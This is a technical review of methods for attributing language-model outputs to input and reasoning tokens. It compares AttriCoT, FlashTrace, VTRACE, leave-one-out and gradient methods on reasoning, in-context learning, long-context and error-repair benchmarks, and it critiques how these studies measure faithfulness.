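For each output unit, Wei and colleagues removed the highest-ranked earlier units one by one, up to 20% of them, and plotted the fall in the output unit's log-probability. The area under this curve, AUPC, is higher for a better ranking. They used three models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model (DS in the table) and the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives the AUPC of AttriCoT, then Thought Anchors, then the best result from asking a language model to rank the units.

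| Benchmark | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 231 / 196 / 136 | 217 / 182 / 154 | 139 / 123 / 62 | 167 / 161 / 72 |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 266 / 235 / 181 | 256 / 221 / 170 | 98 / 84 / 52 | 148 / 134 / 83 |
| MMLU-Pro, 14 subjects | 254 / 223 / 166 | 264 / 228 / 178 | 132 / 119 / 62 | 140 / 128 / 67 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 167 / 149 / 119 | 203 / 176 / 119 | 65 / 54 / 43 | 85 / 70 / 39 |
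| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 277 / 274 / 211 | 348 / 335 / 168 | 174 / 174 / 103 | 292 / 292 / 156 |

On GSM8K, AttriCoT beats the stronger version of Thought Anchors by 3% to 19%. Its lead is 9% to 21% on MATH500, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, but close to zero on ZebraLogic. There, Thought Anchors is slightly ahead for Qwen3-8B, at 292.4 to 291.7, and the gap is much larger than the standard errors only for DS-Qwen-14B. Wei and colleagues kept only the ZebraLogic puzzles on which all four models finished their reasoning, so the puzzles are not a random sample.

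The test is biased towards AttriCoT. AttriCoT's highest-ranked unit is by construction the one whose removal lowers the log-probability most, and the test measures this drop first. Thought Anchors ranks units by a different quantity, so some of its deficit may come from the choice of metric. The comparison shows that AttriCoT finds more influential steps than a prompted model does, but without a random ranking it doesn't show how far any of the methods is above chance.

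Prompting did badly even when the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which is much larger than the models it was explaining. Asking a model which of its steps mattered is therefore a poor substitute for removing them, at least for the models and prompts in this study.

AttriCoT's scores also suggest that the prompt affects later steps directly as well as through the first steps. The question's influence, relative to all earlier text, was high at the start of the output, fell gradually and then rose again between about 50% and 80% of the way through. The rise came later on harder tasks such as ZebraLogic. Wei and colleagues think the models were checking a provisional answer against the question, though they have not yet confirmed this.

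### The last step in five languages

In Roger's problem, the final calculation received nearly all the direct credit. Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Counts?*, found the same pattern in MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated into several languages. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solve the problems in English, French, German, Chinese and Bengali, then used ContextCite to score each written step by its effect on the final number. In all five languages, the last step most often had the highest score.

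They also fitted a line to the scores from the first step to the last. A steeper slope means importance is more concentrated at the end.

| Language | Accuracy | Slope, correct answers | Slope, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.2% | 5.24 | 6.54 |
| French | 48.8% | 4.59 | 4.47 |
| German | 37.6% | 4.98 | 5.27 |
| Chinese | 35.2% | 4.96 | 4.44 |
| Bengali | 3.6% | 9.31 | 12.73 |

Ferrao and colleagues conclude that attribution overemphasises the last step, especially in wrong answers. The difference between wrong and right answers appears in only three of the five languages, and the evidence from one of those, Bengali, is weak. The model solved just 9 of 250 Bengali problems and wrote 1.04 steps on average, so very few chains had separate first and last steps to compare. The analysis also excluded nearly half the English responses because they did not follow the required format.

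The last step also probably doesn't get too much credit. When that step contains the final number, the model only has to copy the number, so a method that measures direct effects should give the step the highest score. This high score doesn't show that the earlier steps were unnecessary, since the last step may have depended on them.

A smaller experiment with gradient scores, using eight problems each in English, French and German, showed the same rise towards the end. The rise persisted when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence or changed "buys" to "does not buy", although accuracy on the negated problems fell to 25%. The location of the credit is therefore weak evidence of whether the reasoning is sound.

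### Tracing back to parts of an image

When a model reasons about a picture, the picture may influence the answer through words in the written reasoning, such as "wearing" and "badge". *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the answer depends on an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th out of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

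Their method, VTRACE, scores the influence of every token on every later token, then adds up the influence along all paths with nearly the same formula as CAGE. It divides all the scores by the largest one, whereas CAGE forces each token's incoming scores to sum to 1. A token in VTRACE can therefore accumulate more credit simply because many paths lead from it.

VTRACE makes two further adjustments for images. It subtracts the average contribution of all image patches from each patch, and the average contribution of all prompt words from each word, so that only a token's distinctive contribution counts. It also rescales the image scores, because text tokens otherwise fill the top of the ranking. To set the scale, it masks the image, the text and both together, then uses Shapley values to split the effect between image and text. If masking the image lowers the log-probability of the response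 by 2, masking the text lowers it by 3 and masking both lowers it by 6, the image gets 2.5 and the text 3.5.

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six benchmarks, using Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives RISE deletion scores for rankings that include both image and text tokens.

| Benchmark | Best other method | Its RISE | VTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar, visual understanding | FlashTrace | 0.204 | 0.180 |
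| MathVista, mathematics with figures | FlashTrace | 0.241 | 0.178 |
| MMMU, college subjects | FlashTrace | 0.178 | 0.159 |
| MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU | FlashTrace | 0.212 | 0.181 |
| MathVerse, geometry and functions | FlashTrace | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| VisualPuzzles, logic puzzles | AttnLRP | 0.255 | 0.207 |

VTRACE's average is 18% lower than that of the best other methods, and 9.3% lower when only image patches are ranked. VTRACE also led on a smaller Qwen model and on InternVL3.5-8B. Its advantage held for both correct and incorrect answers, whereas the main FlashTrace results cover only correct ones. HETA's developers reported very large leads, but in this independent experiment HETA did worse than AttnLRP on all six benchmarks in the table.

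Tracing through the reasoning makes a clear difference here. Without it, VTRACE's average RISE increases from 0.187 to 0.273, which is worse than FlashTrace on most of these benchmarks. Removing the balance between image and text increases it only to 0.200. The contrast with FlashTrace's own ablation on MorehopQA suggests that the value of tracing depends on the scores it starts from and perhaps on the task, so more hops may not always give a more faithful map.

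### When the answer does not depend on the written steps

Tracing assumes that the credit a step receives reflects its real influence on the answer. But a model can write out a calculation and still get its answer another way, for example by working directly from the question.

An older experiment in the blog post *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought* inserted errors into the reasoning of GPT models. Among problems each model had originally solved, the error did not carry through to the answer 68% of the time for GPT-4 and 33% of the time for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 still got 65% right after the error on problems for which it had needed the written reasoning. If a model reads "2 × 3 = 7" and continues with "5 + 6 = 11", the second line can't have relied entirely on the first. The model may have gone back to the prompt or recalculated the 6 internally.

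Attribution on two-hop questions suggests something similar. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that the document needed for the first hop kept a relatively high share of the attribution even when the model was unfaithful to the first step. The paper presents this as a sign of reasoning that the explicit steps don't reveal. This evidence is only suggestive, because a high attribution score itself needs testing.

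When the model ignores most of its working, tracing does little harm if the first set of scores is accurate. Suppose the answer's direct credit is 0.90 for the prompt and 0.10 for the reasoning. A second hop that passes 30% of the reasoning's credit to the prompt raises the prompt's total only from 0.90 to 0.93. Tracing becomes misleading when the base method gives the reasoning 0.90 even though the model barely used it, for example because the model attends strongly to nearby text. IFR is vulnerable to this error because its scores measure contribution, not effect.

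The deletion tests for FlashTrace and VTRACE can't establish whether an attribution map shows what the answer was based on. Both tests keep the original reasoning in place and measure its probability together with the answer's. Because the reasoning is usually far longer than the answer, a map can score well by showing what the reasoning was based on, even if the answer was based on something else.

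One can test whether the written steps matter by corrupting or removing them and letting the model continue. One can measure a prompt sentence's total effect by removing it, having the model reason from the beginning several times, and counting how often the answer changes. Neither experiment assumes that the answer follows from the written steps. Both need far more compute than the methods above because the model has to write new text for every change, while AttriCoT and FlashTrace only process existing text.

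## Abstract and synthetic tasks in which the decisive tokens are known

Some researchers build tasks in which only certain tokens determine the answer, then check whether an attribution method scores those tokens highest. The tokens serve as an approximate answer key for attributions, but the key is valid only if the model relied on them.

### A prompt with one decisive example

Ye and colleagues built such tasks, including the letter puzzle described earlier, and published their results in the Findings of ACL 2025. Each prompt gives worked examples of an unstated rule and then asks a question. All but one of the examples fit two different rules. In the prompt below, every example is a word with a number.

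| Line | Example | Add 2 | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | saw, start, the, too, round: 2 → 4 | fits | fits |
| 6 | which: 1 → 3 | fits | does not fit, since doubling gives 2 |
| 7–10 | work, get, that, white: 2 → 4 | fits | fits |
| Question | I: 3 → ? | 5 | 6 |

The correct answer is 5. The other nine examples all turn 2 into 4, so without line 6, the answer 6 would be just as good. Those nine examples would also fit squaring the number or always writing 4. If any single line other than line 6 is removed, the answer is still clearly 5.

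Line 6 alone doesn't determine the answer, because 1 → 3 also fits tripling, which would give 9. The model needs line 6 and at least one other line, so Ye and colleagues use two measures. Top-1 accuracy is how often the decisive example has the highest score, and top-2 accuracy is how often it has one of the two highest. With ten examples, guessing gives 10% top-1 and 20% top-2 accuracy. The decisive example never comes first in the prompt, because the rule would then become clear only at the second example.

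### The tasks, models and methods

The study has six tasks. The table shows prompts in which the decisive example supports the first of the two rules, but in half of the study's prompts it supports the second.

| Task | What the other examples leave open | Decisive example | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | aaba → b: third letter or odd one out? | kikk → k | ooop → o or p |
| Add-or-multiply | aa → aaaa: add two or double? | vvv → vvvvv | i → iii or ii |
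| Verb-object | "like" + city → True, "love" + animal → False: verb or object? | "like" + animal → True | "love" + city → False or True |
| Tense-article | "The" + -ing verb → True, "A" + past tense → False: tense or article? | "A" + -ing verb → True | "The" + past tense → False or True |
| Pos-title | Title case with an adjective → True, lower case without one → False: adjective or title case? | lower case with an adjective → True | title case without an adjective → False or True |
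| Associative recall | Nothing; the model only looks up a pair | g → 3 | g → 3 |

Ye and colleagues used Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion, and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned the models separately for each task, except for the largest Gemma model, which could already do associative recall. The models then answered at least 94% of prompts correctly in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and task. They tested attribution on 360 prompts per task, excluding those the model answered incorrectly.

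They compared leave-one-out (which they call input erasure), gradient size, input times gradient and integrated gradients. For the gradient methods, an example's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. For leave-one-out, they hid the whole example from the attention heads in every layer, so the other tokens kept their positions. All the methods except integrated gradients explained the model's preference for the correct answer $y$ over $y'$, the answer under the other rule. The leave-one-out score of example $e$ is then

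$$s_e = \big[p(y \mid X) - p(y' \mid X)\big] - \big[p(y \mid X \setminus e) - p(y' \mid X \setminus e)\big]$$

Suppose a model gives 5 a probability of 0.97 and 6 a probability of 0.02. Without line 6, these probabilities change to 0.40 and 0.55, so line 6 scores 0.95 − (−0.15) = 1.10. Without line 1, they change to 0.96 and 0.03, so line 1 scores only 0.02.

### Which methods found the decisive example

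Leave-one-out generally did best on both measures. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the design favours it, because the decisive example is by definition the one whose removal makes the task ambiguous. Gradient size was usually the best of the three gradient methods, especially on top-2 accuracy, and integrated gradients was the worst of them on all six tasks.

Attention weights generally did badly. A simple baseline that chose the example most similar in spelling to the question and its answer was fairly strong, though gradient size often beat it. Asking the models which example had been most helpful worked well for larger models on associative recall but rarely elsewhere. No method worked well on verb-object, tense-article or pos-title.

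Most of these accuracies appear only as bar charts, but Ye and colleagues give numbers for leave-one-out on the smallest Gemma model. They also removed the decisive example and measured how often this model still answered correctly for each possible correct rule.

| Task | Correct without the decisive example, by rule | Top-1 | Top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | third letter 98.0%, odd one out 0.5% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
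| Add-or-multiply | 34.5% for one rule, 65.5% for the other | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| Verb-object | verb 100%, object 0% | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| Tense-article | tense 98.0%, article 2.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Pos-title | adjective 68.5%, title case 31.5% | 51.1% | 59.0% |

The two versions of the paper label the rules of add-or-multiply in opposite ways, so it is unclear which of them the model preferred.

### When the model does not need the evidence

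A model may reach the right answer without relying on the tokens that this kind of answer key marks as decisive. In the verb-object task, for example, Gemma-2-2B always follows the verb rule when the decisive example is absent, so when that rule is correct, the model would have given the right answer without the example.

If removing an example changes nothing, zero is the correct leave-one-out score for it. The problem is therefore better described as a failure of the answer key than as a failure of leave-one-out to compute a proper score, which is how Ye and colleagues treat it. On verb-object, a perfectly accurate leave-one-out method would find the decisive example in the half of the prompts where the object rule is correct, and would have to guess in the other half. Its expected accuracy would be about 55% for top-1 and 60% for top-2, only slightly above the actual 50.3% and 56.1%.

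Default rules don't explain why top-1 accuracy was 92.2% on add-or-multiply but 51.1% on pos-title, since the model's preferences were similarly mixed on both. In every task in the table, about half the answers stay the same after the removal, because the remaining prompt gives no reason to prefer either rule. But leave-one-out measures probabilities, so it can detect that a model has become less certain even if its answer doesn't change. Gemma may have become uncertain on add-or-multiply but guessed confidently on pos-title, though the published accuracies don't show whether it did.

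It would also be wrong to conclude that Gemma ignored the decisive example on verb-object. With that example in the prompt, it answered correctly whichever rule applied:

| Decisive example | Rule that Gemma-2-2B follows |
|---|---|
| Supports the verb rule | Verb |
| Missing | Verb |
| Supports the object rule | Object |

When the verb rule is correct, removing the example has no effect, but swapping it for one that supports the object rule reverses the answer. Whether the example matters therefore depends on the intervention, which is why Madsen and colleagues specify a family of interventions in their definition of faithfulness. A fairer test would either score the methods against the effects of such swaps or use only prompts in which removing the decisive example changes the answer. The second option would favour leave-one-out even more, since leave-one-out would also be used to select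 the prompts.

Ye and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models without any examples. The models scored at or below chance, so they had not learned to answer from the question alone. This check can't detect a default rule, because a model that always follows the verb rule is right half the time. Splitting the results by rule, as in the table above, does detect it.

Associative recall is the fairest of the six tasks. It has no competing rule, and a model could get the number right only by chance without the pair g → 3, so failures on this task count against the attribution methods. Ye and colleagues report that some methods frequently failed even here.

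### More examples, larger models and written reasoning

The preprint *Can Input Attributions Interpret the Inductive Reasoning Process Elicited in In-Context Learning?* (2024) repeated the experiment with 50 and 100 examples per prompt, which lowers the chance level for top-1 accuracy to 2% and 1%. On Gemma-2-2B, the gradient methods mostly kept their accuracy or improved. The preprint reports results for 24 combinations of model and task, using two Gemma and two Llama models. In 16 of them, the accuracy of gradient size tended to rise with the number of examples, in one case by 49 points. In the other eight, it changed by at most 7 points. Input times gradient showed no consistent trend.

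A likely reason is that each ambiguous example matters less among 99 examples than among ten, so the decisive one stands out more. The model's own choice of the most helpful example became less accurate in all 24 combinations, by 6 to 10 points in 11 of them. The accuracy of random guessing would drop by 9 points, from 10% to 1%, so in many of these cases the models were probably guessing from the start.

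Increasing model size had the opposite effect. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, while the models' own choices got better, especially on linear-or-distinct and associative recall. Ye and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally harder to interpret with gradients. That may be right, but they report the default rules only for the 2-billion-parameter model. If larger models have stronger defaults, their answers would depend on the decisive example less often, and the gradient methods' accuracy would fall even if the maps were just as faithful.

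Attribution accuracy drops almost to chance when a model writes out its reasoning. Ye and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B to solve add-or-multiply prompts step by step, including the one with "which", and computed attributions only for its final answer.

| Method | Top-1 | Top-2 | Share of attribution on the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
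| Gradient size | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Input times gradient | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |
| Chance | 10% | 20% | – |

Leave-one-out is the best method when the model answers directly, but its top-2 accuracy falls below chance when the model reasons first. Once the model has written that the rule is to add 2, it no longer needs line 6 to produce the 5. The paper describes gradient size as still superior, which is true only of top-2 accuracy. Unlike FlashTrace and CAGE, none of these methods traces attribution back through the reasoning.

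### Why simple methods sometimes win

Input times gradient and integrated gradients were meant to improve on the plain gradient, but they gave poor results. One explanation is that input times gradient also depends on the length of each token's embedding. According to Ye and colleagues, that length mostly reflects properties such as how common a word is, regardless of context. This adds noise in prompts made of letters, numbers and random words. The products, unlike the size of a gradient, can also be negative, so token scores within one example may cancel out when they are added.

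Integrated gradients follows a path from the zero vector to the input. For a single word such as "excellent", this path might pass near "okay" and "good", which gives the intermediate points some meaning. A prompt with all its embeddings scaled down to 40% may no longer express any task, so the gradients there provide little information about the rule. Starting from padding tokens instead of zero vectors gave worse results on Gemma-2-2B.

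The comparison was also slightly unequal, because integrated gradients explained only the probability of the correct answer, while the other methods explained the preference between two answers. This probably matters little, since the preprint reports very similar patterns when the other methods also explained a single answer.

The overall pattern was the same when Ye and colleagues used each example's highest token score instead of the sum. This suggests that gradient size does not win simply because adding up positive scores favours longer examples, such as the decisive vvv → vvvvv, which has eight letters to the six in aa → aaaa.

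The results also depend partly on the test, which rewards identifying the example the answer is sensitive to. Gradients measure that sensitivity directly. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues had already given a reason to expect less of integrated gradients here.

Results also depend on the position of the decisive example, which an average over positions can hide. On the verb-object task with Gemma-2-2B, leave-one-out and gradient size did better when the decisive example came early, while integrated gradients did better on associative recall when it came late.

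### Needles, chains and long documents

Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace and five other methods on RULER, whose designers hid the evidence in irrelevant text. In a needle task, sentences such as "The special magic number for X is Y" are scattered among essays, and the model has to report the numbers. Variable tracking, which Pan and colleagues also used as their example of information absorption, uses assignments such as A = 7301 and B = A. The HotpotQA version mixes the two or more paragraphs that support an answer with irrelevant ones.

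The team tested Qwen-3 8B on contexts of 1,024 tokens, using 100 correctly answered prompts per dataset, or 66 for HotpotQA. As before, the recovery rate covers the top 10% of input tokens, so random scoring would give about 10%. To save time, the team scored whole sentences when using leave-one-out, ReAGent and context length probing.

| Setting | Leave-one-out | ReAGent | Context length probing | IFR | AttnLRP | FlashTrace |
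|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle, 2 keys | 39.1% | 24.4% | 39.9% | 47.1% | 21.5% | 48.3% |
| Needle, 4 keys | 9.0% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 32.8% | 20.4% | 41.3% |
| Needle, 8 keys | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Needle, 2 values for one key | 25.5% | 18.0% | 20.7% | 57.5% | 25.4% | 55.6% |
| Needle, 4 values | 16.1% | 15.6% | 14.6% | 45.2% | 24.3% | 51.6% |
| Needle, 8 values | 8.0% | 7.4% | 7.3% | 17.9% | 15.9% | 20.4% |
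| Tracking, 3 chains of 2 hops | 6.0% | 4.5% | 13.0% | 13.6% | 21.2% | 69.8% |
| Tracking, 4 hops | 2.7% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 25.3% | 22.9% | 75.5% |
| Tracking, 6 hops | 5.1% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 20.2% | 20.2% | 65.9% |
| Tracking, 10 hops | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 15.5% | 17.3% | 51.4% |
| HotpotQA | 32.9% | 22.2% | 33.5% | 26.8% | 18.9% | 38.4% |

FlashTrace leads in nine of the eleven settings, and by a very large margin on variable tracking. IFR beats it with two values per key, and AttnLRP beats it by 0.1 points with eight keys.

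With eight keys, though, every method scores below the 10% that random scores would achieve. Across the whole table, 23 of the 66 rates are below 10%. Rates as low as 1% suggest that a method consistently ranks other tokens at the top. These are most likely the tokens of the question, which the model certainly needs but which aren't counted as evidence. A method that scores whole sentences would then fill much of the top 10% with them.

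The rates in different rows are not directly comparable either. The top 10% of 1,024 tokens is 102 tokens, so if eight needle sentences have 20 tokens each, even a perfect map can recover only 64% of their 160 tokens.

### Two tests that disagree

The deletion tests on the same prompts give different results. IFR and FlashTrace have the two best (lowest) RISE scores in every setting, but the gap between them is usually small.

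| Setting | RISE: IFR | RISE: FlashTrace | MAS: IFR | MAS: FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle, 2 keys | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.163 |
| Needle, 4 keys | 0.115 | 0.113 | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| Needle, 8 keys | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.460 | 0.427 |
| Needle, 2 values | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.134 | 0.157 |
| Needle, 4 values | 0.073 | 0.070 | 0.142 | 0.160 |
| Needle, 8 values | 0.205 | 0.183 | 0.275 | 0.248 |
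| Tracking, 3 chains of 2 hops | 0.161 | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.187 |
| Tracking, 4 hops | 0.102 | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.166 |
| Tracking, 6 hops | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.173 | 0.179 |
| Tracking, 10 hops | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.201 | 0.198 |
| HotpotQA | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.166 | 0.128 |

On four-hop tracking, FlashTrace recovers 75.5% of the evidence tokens and IFR recovers 25.3%, yet IFR has a slightly better RISE score, 0.102 against 0.110. The small difference in RISE could be chance, but it is unclear why such a large difference in recovery has no effect on RISE.

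Suppose the text contains the chain A = 7301, B = A, C = B and D = C, and the model's output depends on all four statements. One attribution map ranks all four at the top, and another ranks only B = A at the top. If the statements are equally long, the recovery rates are 100% and 25%. But deleting B = A alone breaks the chain, so the probability of the original output collapses almost immediately for both maps, and their RISE scores are nearly the same.

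A deletion test can therefore show that a map's top-ranked tokens include something necessary, but not that they include everything necessary. A sufficiency test, which shows the model only the top-ranked tokens, could distinguish the two maps because only the complete one would preserve the chain. Pan and colleagues used only the deletion test.

The recovery rate counts every token of an evidence sentence equally, including the equals sign and the words "special magic number". A map that highlights only the variable names may therefore cover everything the model needs and still have a low recovery rate. IFR's 25.3% might mean that it found only one statement in four, which would be a serious omission, or that it found the most important quarter of each statement, which might make it the more precise map.

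IFR beats FlashTrace on MAS in six of the eleven settings, and broken chains may help explain this too. MAS penalizes a map if it still has credit left once the output has collapsed. A map that spreads its credit over all four statements has some left after the first is removed, so MAS can penalize it for crediting the whole chain.

### Real facts and longer contexts

On HotpotQA, leave-one-out recovers more of the evidence than IFR (32.9% against 26.8%) but has a worse RISE score (0.133 against 0.074, where lower is better). The labeled evidence consists of whole paragraphs, including sentences the model may not need. This suits leave-one-out, which gives every token in a sentence the same score.

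HotpotQA also asks about real facts, so it has the same weakness as HETA's test with distractor paragraphs. Pan and colleagues keep only correct answers because, they note, recovery makes sense only if the model has used the evidence, but a correct answer may also come from memory. Asking each question without the paragraphs and dropping those the model still gets right would remove most such cases. The needle and tracking tasks are safer because their random numbers can't be in the model's memory.

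Pan and colleagues' needle and tracking results can't show that competing methods get worse as contexts grow while FlashTrace does not, as they claim, because all of these tests use 1,024 tokens and vary only the number of keys, values or hops. They did test longer contexts on HotpotQA, where they also included wrong answers. FlashTrace's RISE score fell from 0.036 at 2,048 tokens to 0.025 at 4,096, which they describe as an improvement. But IFR's score also fell, from 0.059 to 0.040, as did AttnLRP's, from 0.383 to 0.232. Scores naturally improve when more of the context is irrelevant, because a method then has more text it can correctly rank last.

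### Grid puzzles

In each puzzle in ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Challenge, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation and must produce the result for a new grid. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) describes a way to present these puzzles to language models as text, with one digit per cell and one line per row. Each cell is then a single token, so an attribution map would give one score per cell.

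There is very little evidence on how faithful such maps are. In *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built 600 simplified puzzles, each with one basic operation such as moving, recolouring or mirroring a shape. They show gradient maps for two puzzles, one that Mistral-7B got wrong and one it got right. In the puzzle it got wrong, the model should have moved a 6 two cells to the right but left it in place. The map gave little weight to the cells that had moved in the examples and more to those that had stayed the same. Wu and colleagues conclude that models struggle partly because they can't identify the relevant information in the examples.

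One map can't support that conclusion, especially without a test of its faithfulness. Mistral solved only 2 of 100 puzzles of this type, so its answer may have had little to do with the examples. It may not have been able to read the grids. When Wu and colleagues asked it about the grids themselves, it gave the right size 32% of the time and never located a shape's corners correctly.

A removal test could hide cells from the attention heads, as Ye and colleagues did with whole examples. This would at least keep the grid's layout, whereas deleting a cell makes its row too short, and replacing it with 0 turns it black, which makes a different puzzle. Their design would also work for grid puzzles. In most of the examples, a shape could move two cells to the right and reach the edge, which fits both "move two cells" and "move to the edge". One example in a wider grid, where the shape stops short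 of the edge, would decide between the rules. The same approach could work for analogies and matrix puzzles, as long as the designers also check what the model answers without the decisive example.

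## Tests that repair a wrong answer

If an attribution map shows what caused a model's mistake, changing the highest-scored tokens should correct it. Tan and colleagues tested this on failures from ordinary benchmarks, without planting a decisive token. In each failed answer, they found the first token that departed from a correct path and chose a token that should have come instead. They used AttnLRP to attribute the difference between the two tokens' logits to the preceding text.

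### Why two logits are better than one

One prompt asks for a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls", where "and" would have been fine. The contributions below are invented.

| Part of the context | To the logit of the comma | To the logit of "and" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "halls" | 7.0 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
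| "Shakespearean" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "commas" | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Everything else | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Total | 12.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

A map of the comma's logit alone would highlight "halls", because a comma often follows a noun. But "and" often follows a noun too, so most of that contribution cancels out in the difference between the two logits. By that measure, "Shakespearean" had the most influence on the choice. The word "commas" raises the comma's logit a little but raises the logit of "and" more, so its contribution changes from positive to negative.

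*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced this approach for language models. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", input times gradient tends to highlight the last word, "from", which requires a verb ending in -ing. Asking why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" highlights "dog", and asking why it preferred "barking" to "walking" highlights "stop". On sentence pairs in which a known word determines the grammar, contrastive maps generally identified that word better than ordinary maps, which did not always do better than random scores.

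Contrastive maps helped people only slightly. Ten graduate students predicted GPT-2's choices correctly 61.4% of the time without a map, 64.0% with ordinary input times gradient and 65.6% with the contrastive version. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) found that contrastive and ordinary maps agreed closely on four text-classification datasets. This may be because, when there are only a few labels, evidence for one is mostly evidence against the others. In next-token prediction, each token has tens of thousands of competitors, so a contrast has more shared evidence to remove.

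### Finding the wrong token and its replacement

Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures. Limited computing power kept them to models of up to 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Task | Model that failed | Failures | Share used for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% |
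| EvalPlus | Short programs | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% |
| GAIA2 | Agent tasks | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% |

They switched off the models' thinking mode except on GAIA2, so the MATH results do not cover long chains of reasoning tokens. They also used larger Qwen3 models for comparison and Olmo-3-7B-Think to follow changes during training.

The researchers had GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking each independently propose the first wrong token. People then checked the cases where at least two of the four proposals matched.

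| Benchmark | Agreement by chance | Exact agreement | Agreement within three tokens | People approved, exact agreement | People approved, within three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 7.7% | 74.3% | 89.2% | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| MATH | 1.2% | 56.0% | 88.0% | 78.6% | 86.4% |
| EvalPlus | 7.1% | 57.4% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 97.3% |

These rates are far above chance, but agreement between only two of four models is a weak standard. A three-token margin is also too loose for a map that explains a single position, because the model was predicting a different token three positions earlier. Tan and colleagues state that agreement was high on all the benchmarks, but they give no figures for GAIA2, which has the longest logs.

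Even a careful reader may misidentify where a solution went wrong. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated 64 continuations from each position in a solution and looked for tokens after which the share of correct answers dropped sharply. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, that share fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another, then recovered to 80% when the model began to correct itself. Neither token was the visible arithmetic error. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024), which also used 64 continuations per token, reports that the tokens that decide a failure are often not the ones people mark as errors.

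Tan and colleagues partly guard against this problem by requiring the replacement token to put the answer back on a correct path. They looked for a replacement among the model's ten most likely tokens, then among those of a larger model, and finally chose one by hand. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the replacement's by more than 1.

The search for a replacement excluded 67% of the failures on IFEval, 68% on GAIA2, 38% on MATH and 37% on EvalPlus. Roughly a fifth of all the failures remain, those that a single token could correct. Mistakes that build up over several steps are mostly missing, and so are tasks the model could not have done anyway. The choice of replacement seems less important. The team tried three other replacements for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same.

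### How many tokens it takes

For the repair test, Tan and colleagues picked 60 failures at random from the four benchmarks. They masked the context tokens in order of their scores until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction.

| Scores | Average number of tokens masked | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

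The standard for "repaired" is loose, because the model only had to drop the wrong token and did not have to choose the right one or finish with a correct answer. The comma failure would have counted as repaired even if the model had followed "halls" with a semicolon or gibberish. The repair rate is also less informative than the token count, because masking enough of a prompt will change almost any prediction.

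The test has no random-token control, so we don't know how good 1.7 is. If each additional randomly chosen token had a 30% chance of displacing the error, random masking would need about 3.3 tokens on average (1/0.3) and would beat the plain gradient. If the chance were 2%, random masking would need 50 tokens, and all three methods would be far better than random. The higher rate is plausible because the IFEval prompts average only 54 tokens. A second useful control would mask the most recent tokens first, since changing the last word of a sentence often changes the next one.

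Such controls are an old idea. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) compared the effect of removing the top-ranked item with that of removing a random one. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) compared attention rankings with random rankings by how much of the model's internal representation had to be removed before a decision changed. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) reports that replacing critical tokens in a chain of reasoning improved accuracy much more than replacing random ones. *Debug-XAI*, Microsoft's code for the study by Tan and colleagues, doesn't include the prompts or failure traces, so outsiders would have to collect new failures to add the missing control.

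The comparison between methods is still useful because all three were tested on the same failures with the same masking. It suggests that LRP ranks the tokens behind an error better than the plain gradient does. Part of that advantage may come from how the scores treat sign. If the gradient scores measure only size, some of their top tokens will oppose the error, and masking those tokens will strengthen it. AttnLRP and CP-LRP differ by only 0.3 tokens, with no measure of variation, and Tan and colleagues call the two comparable.

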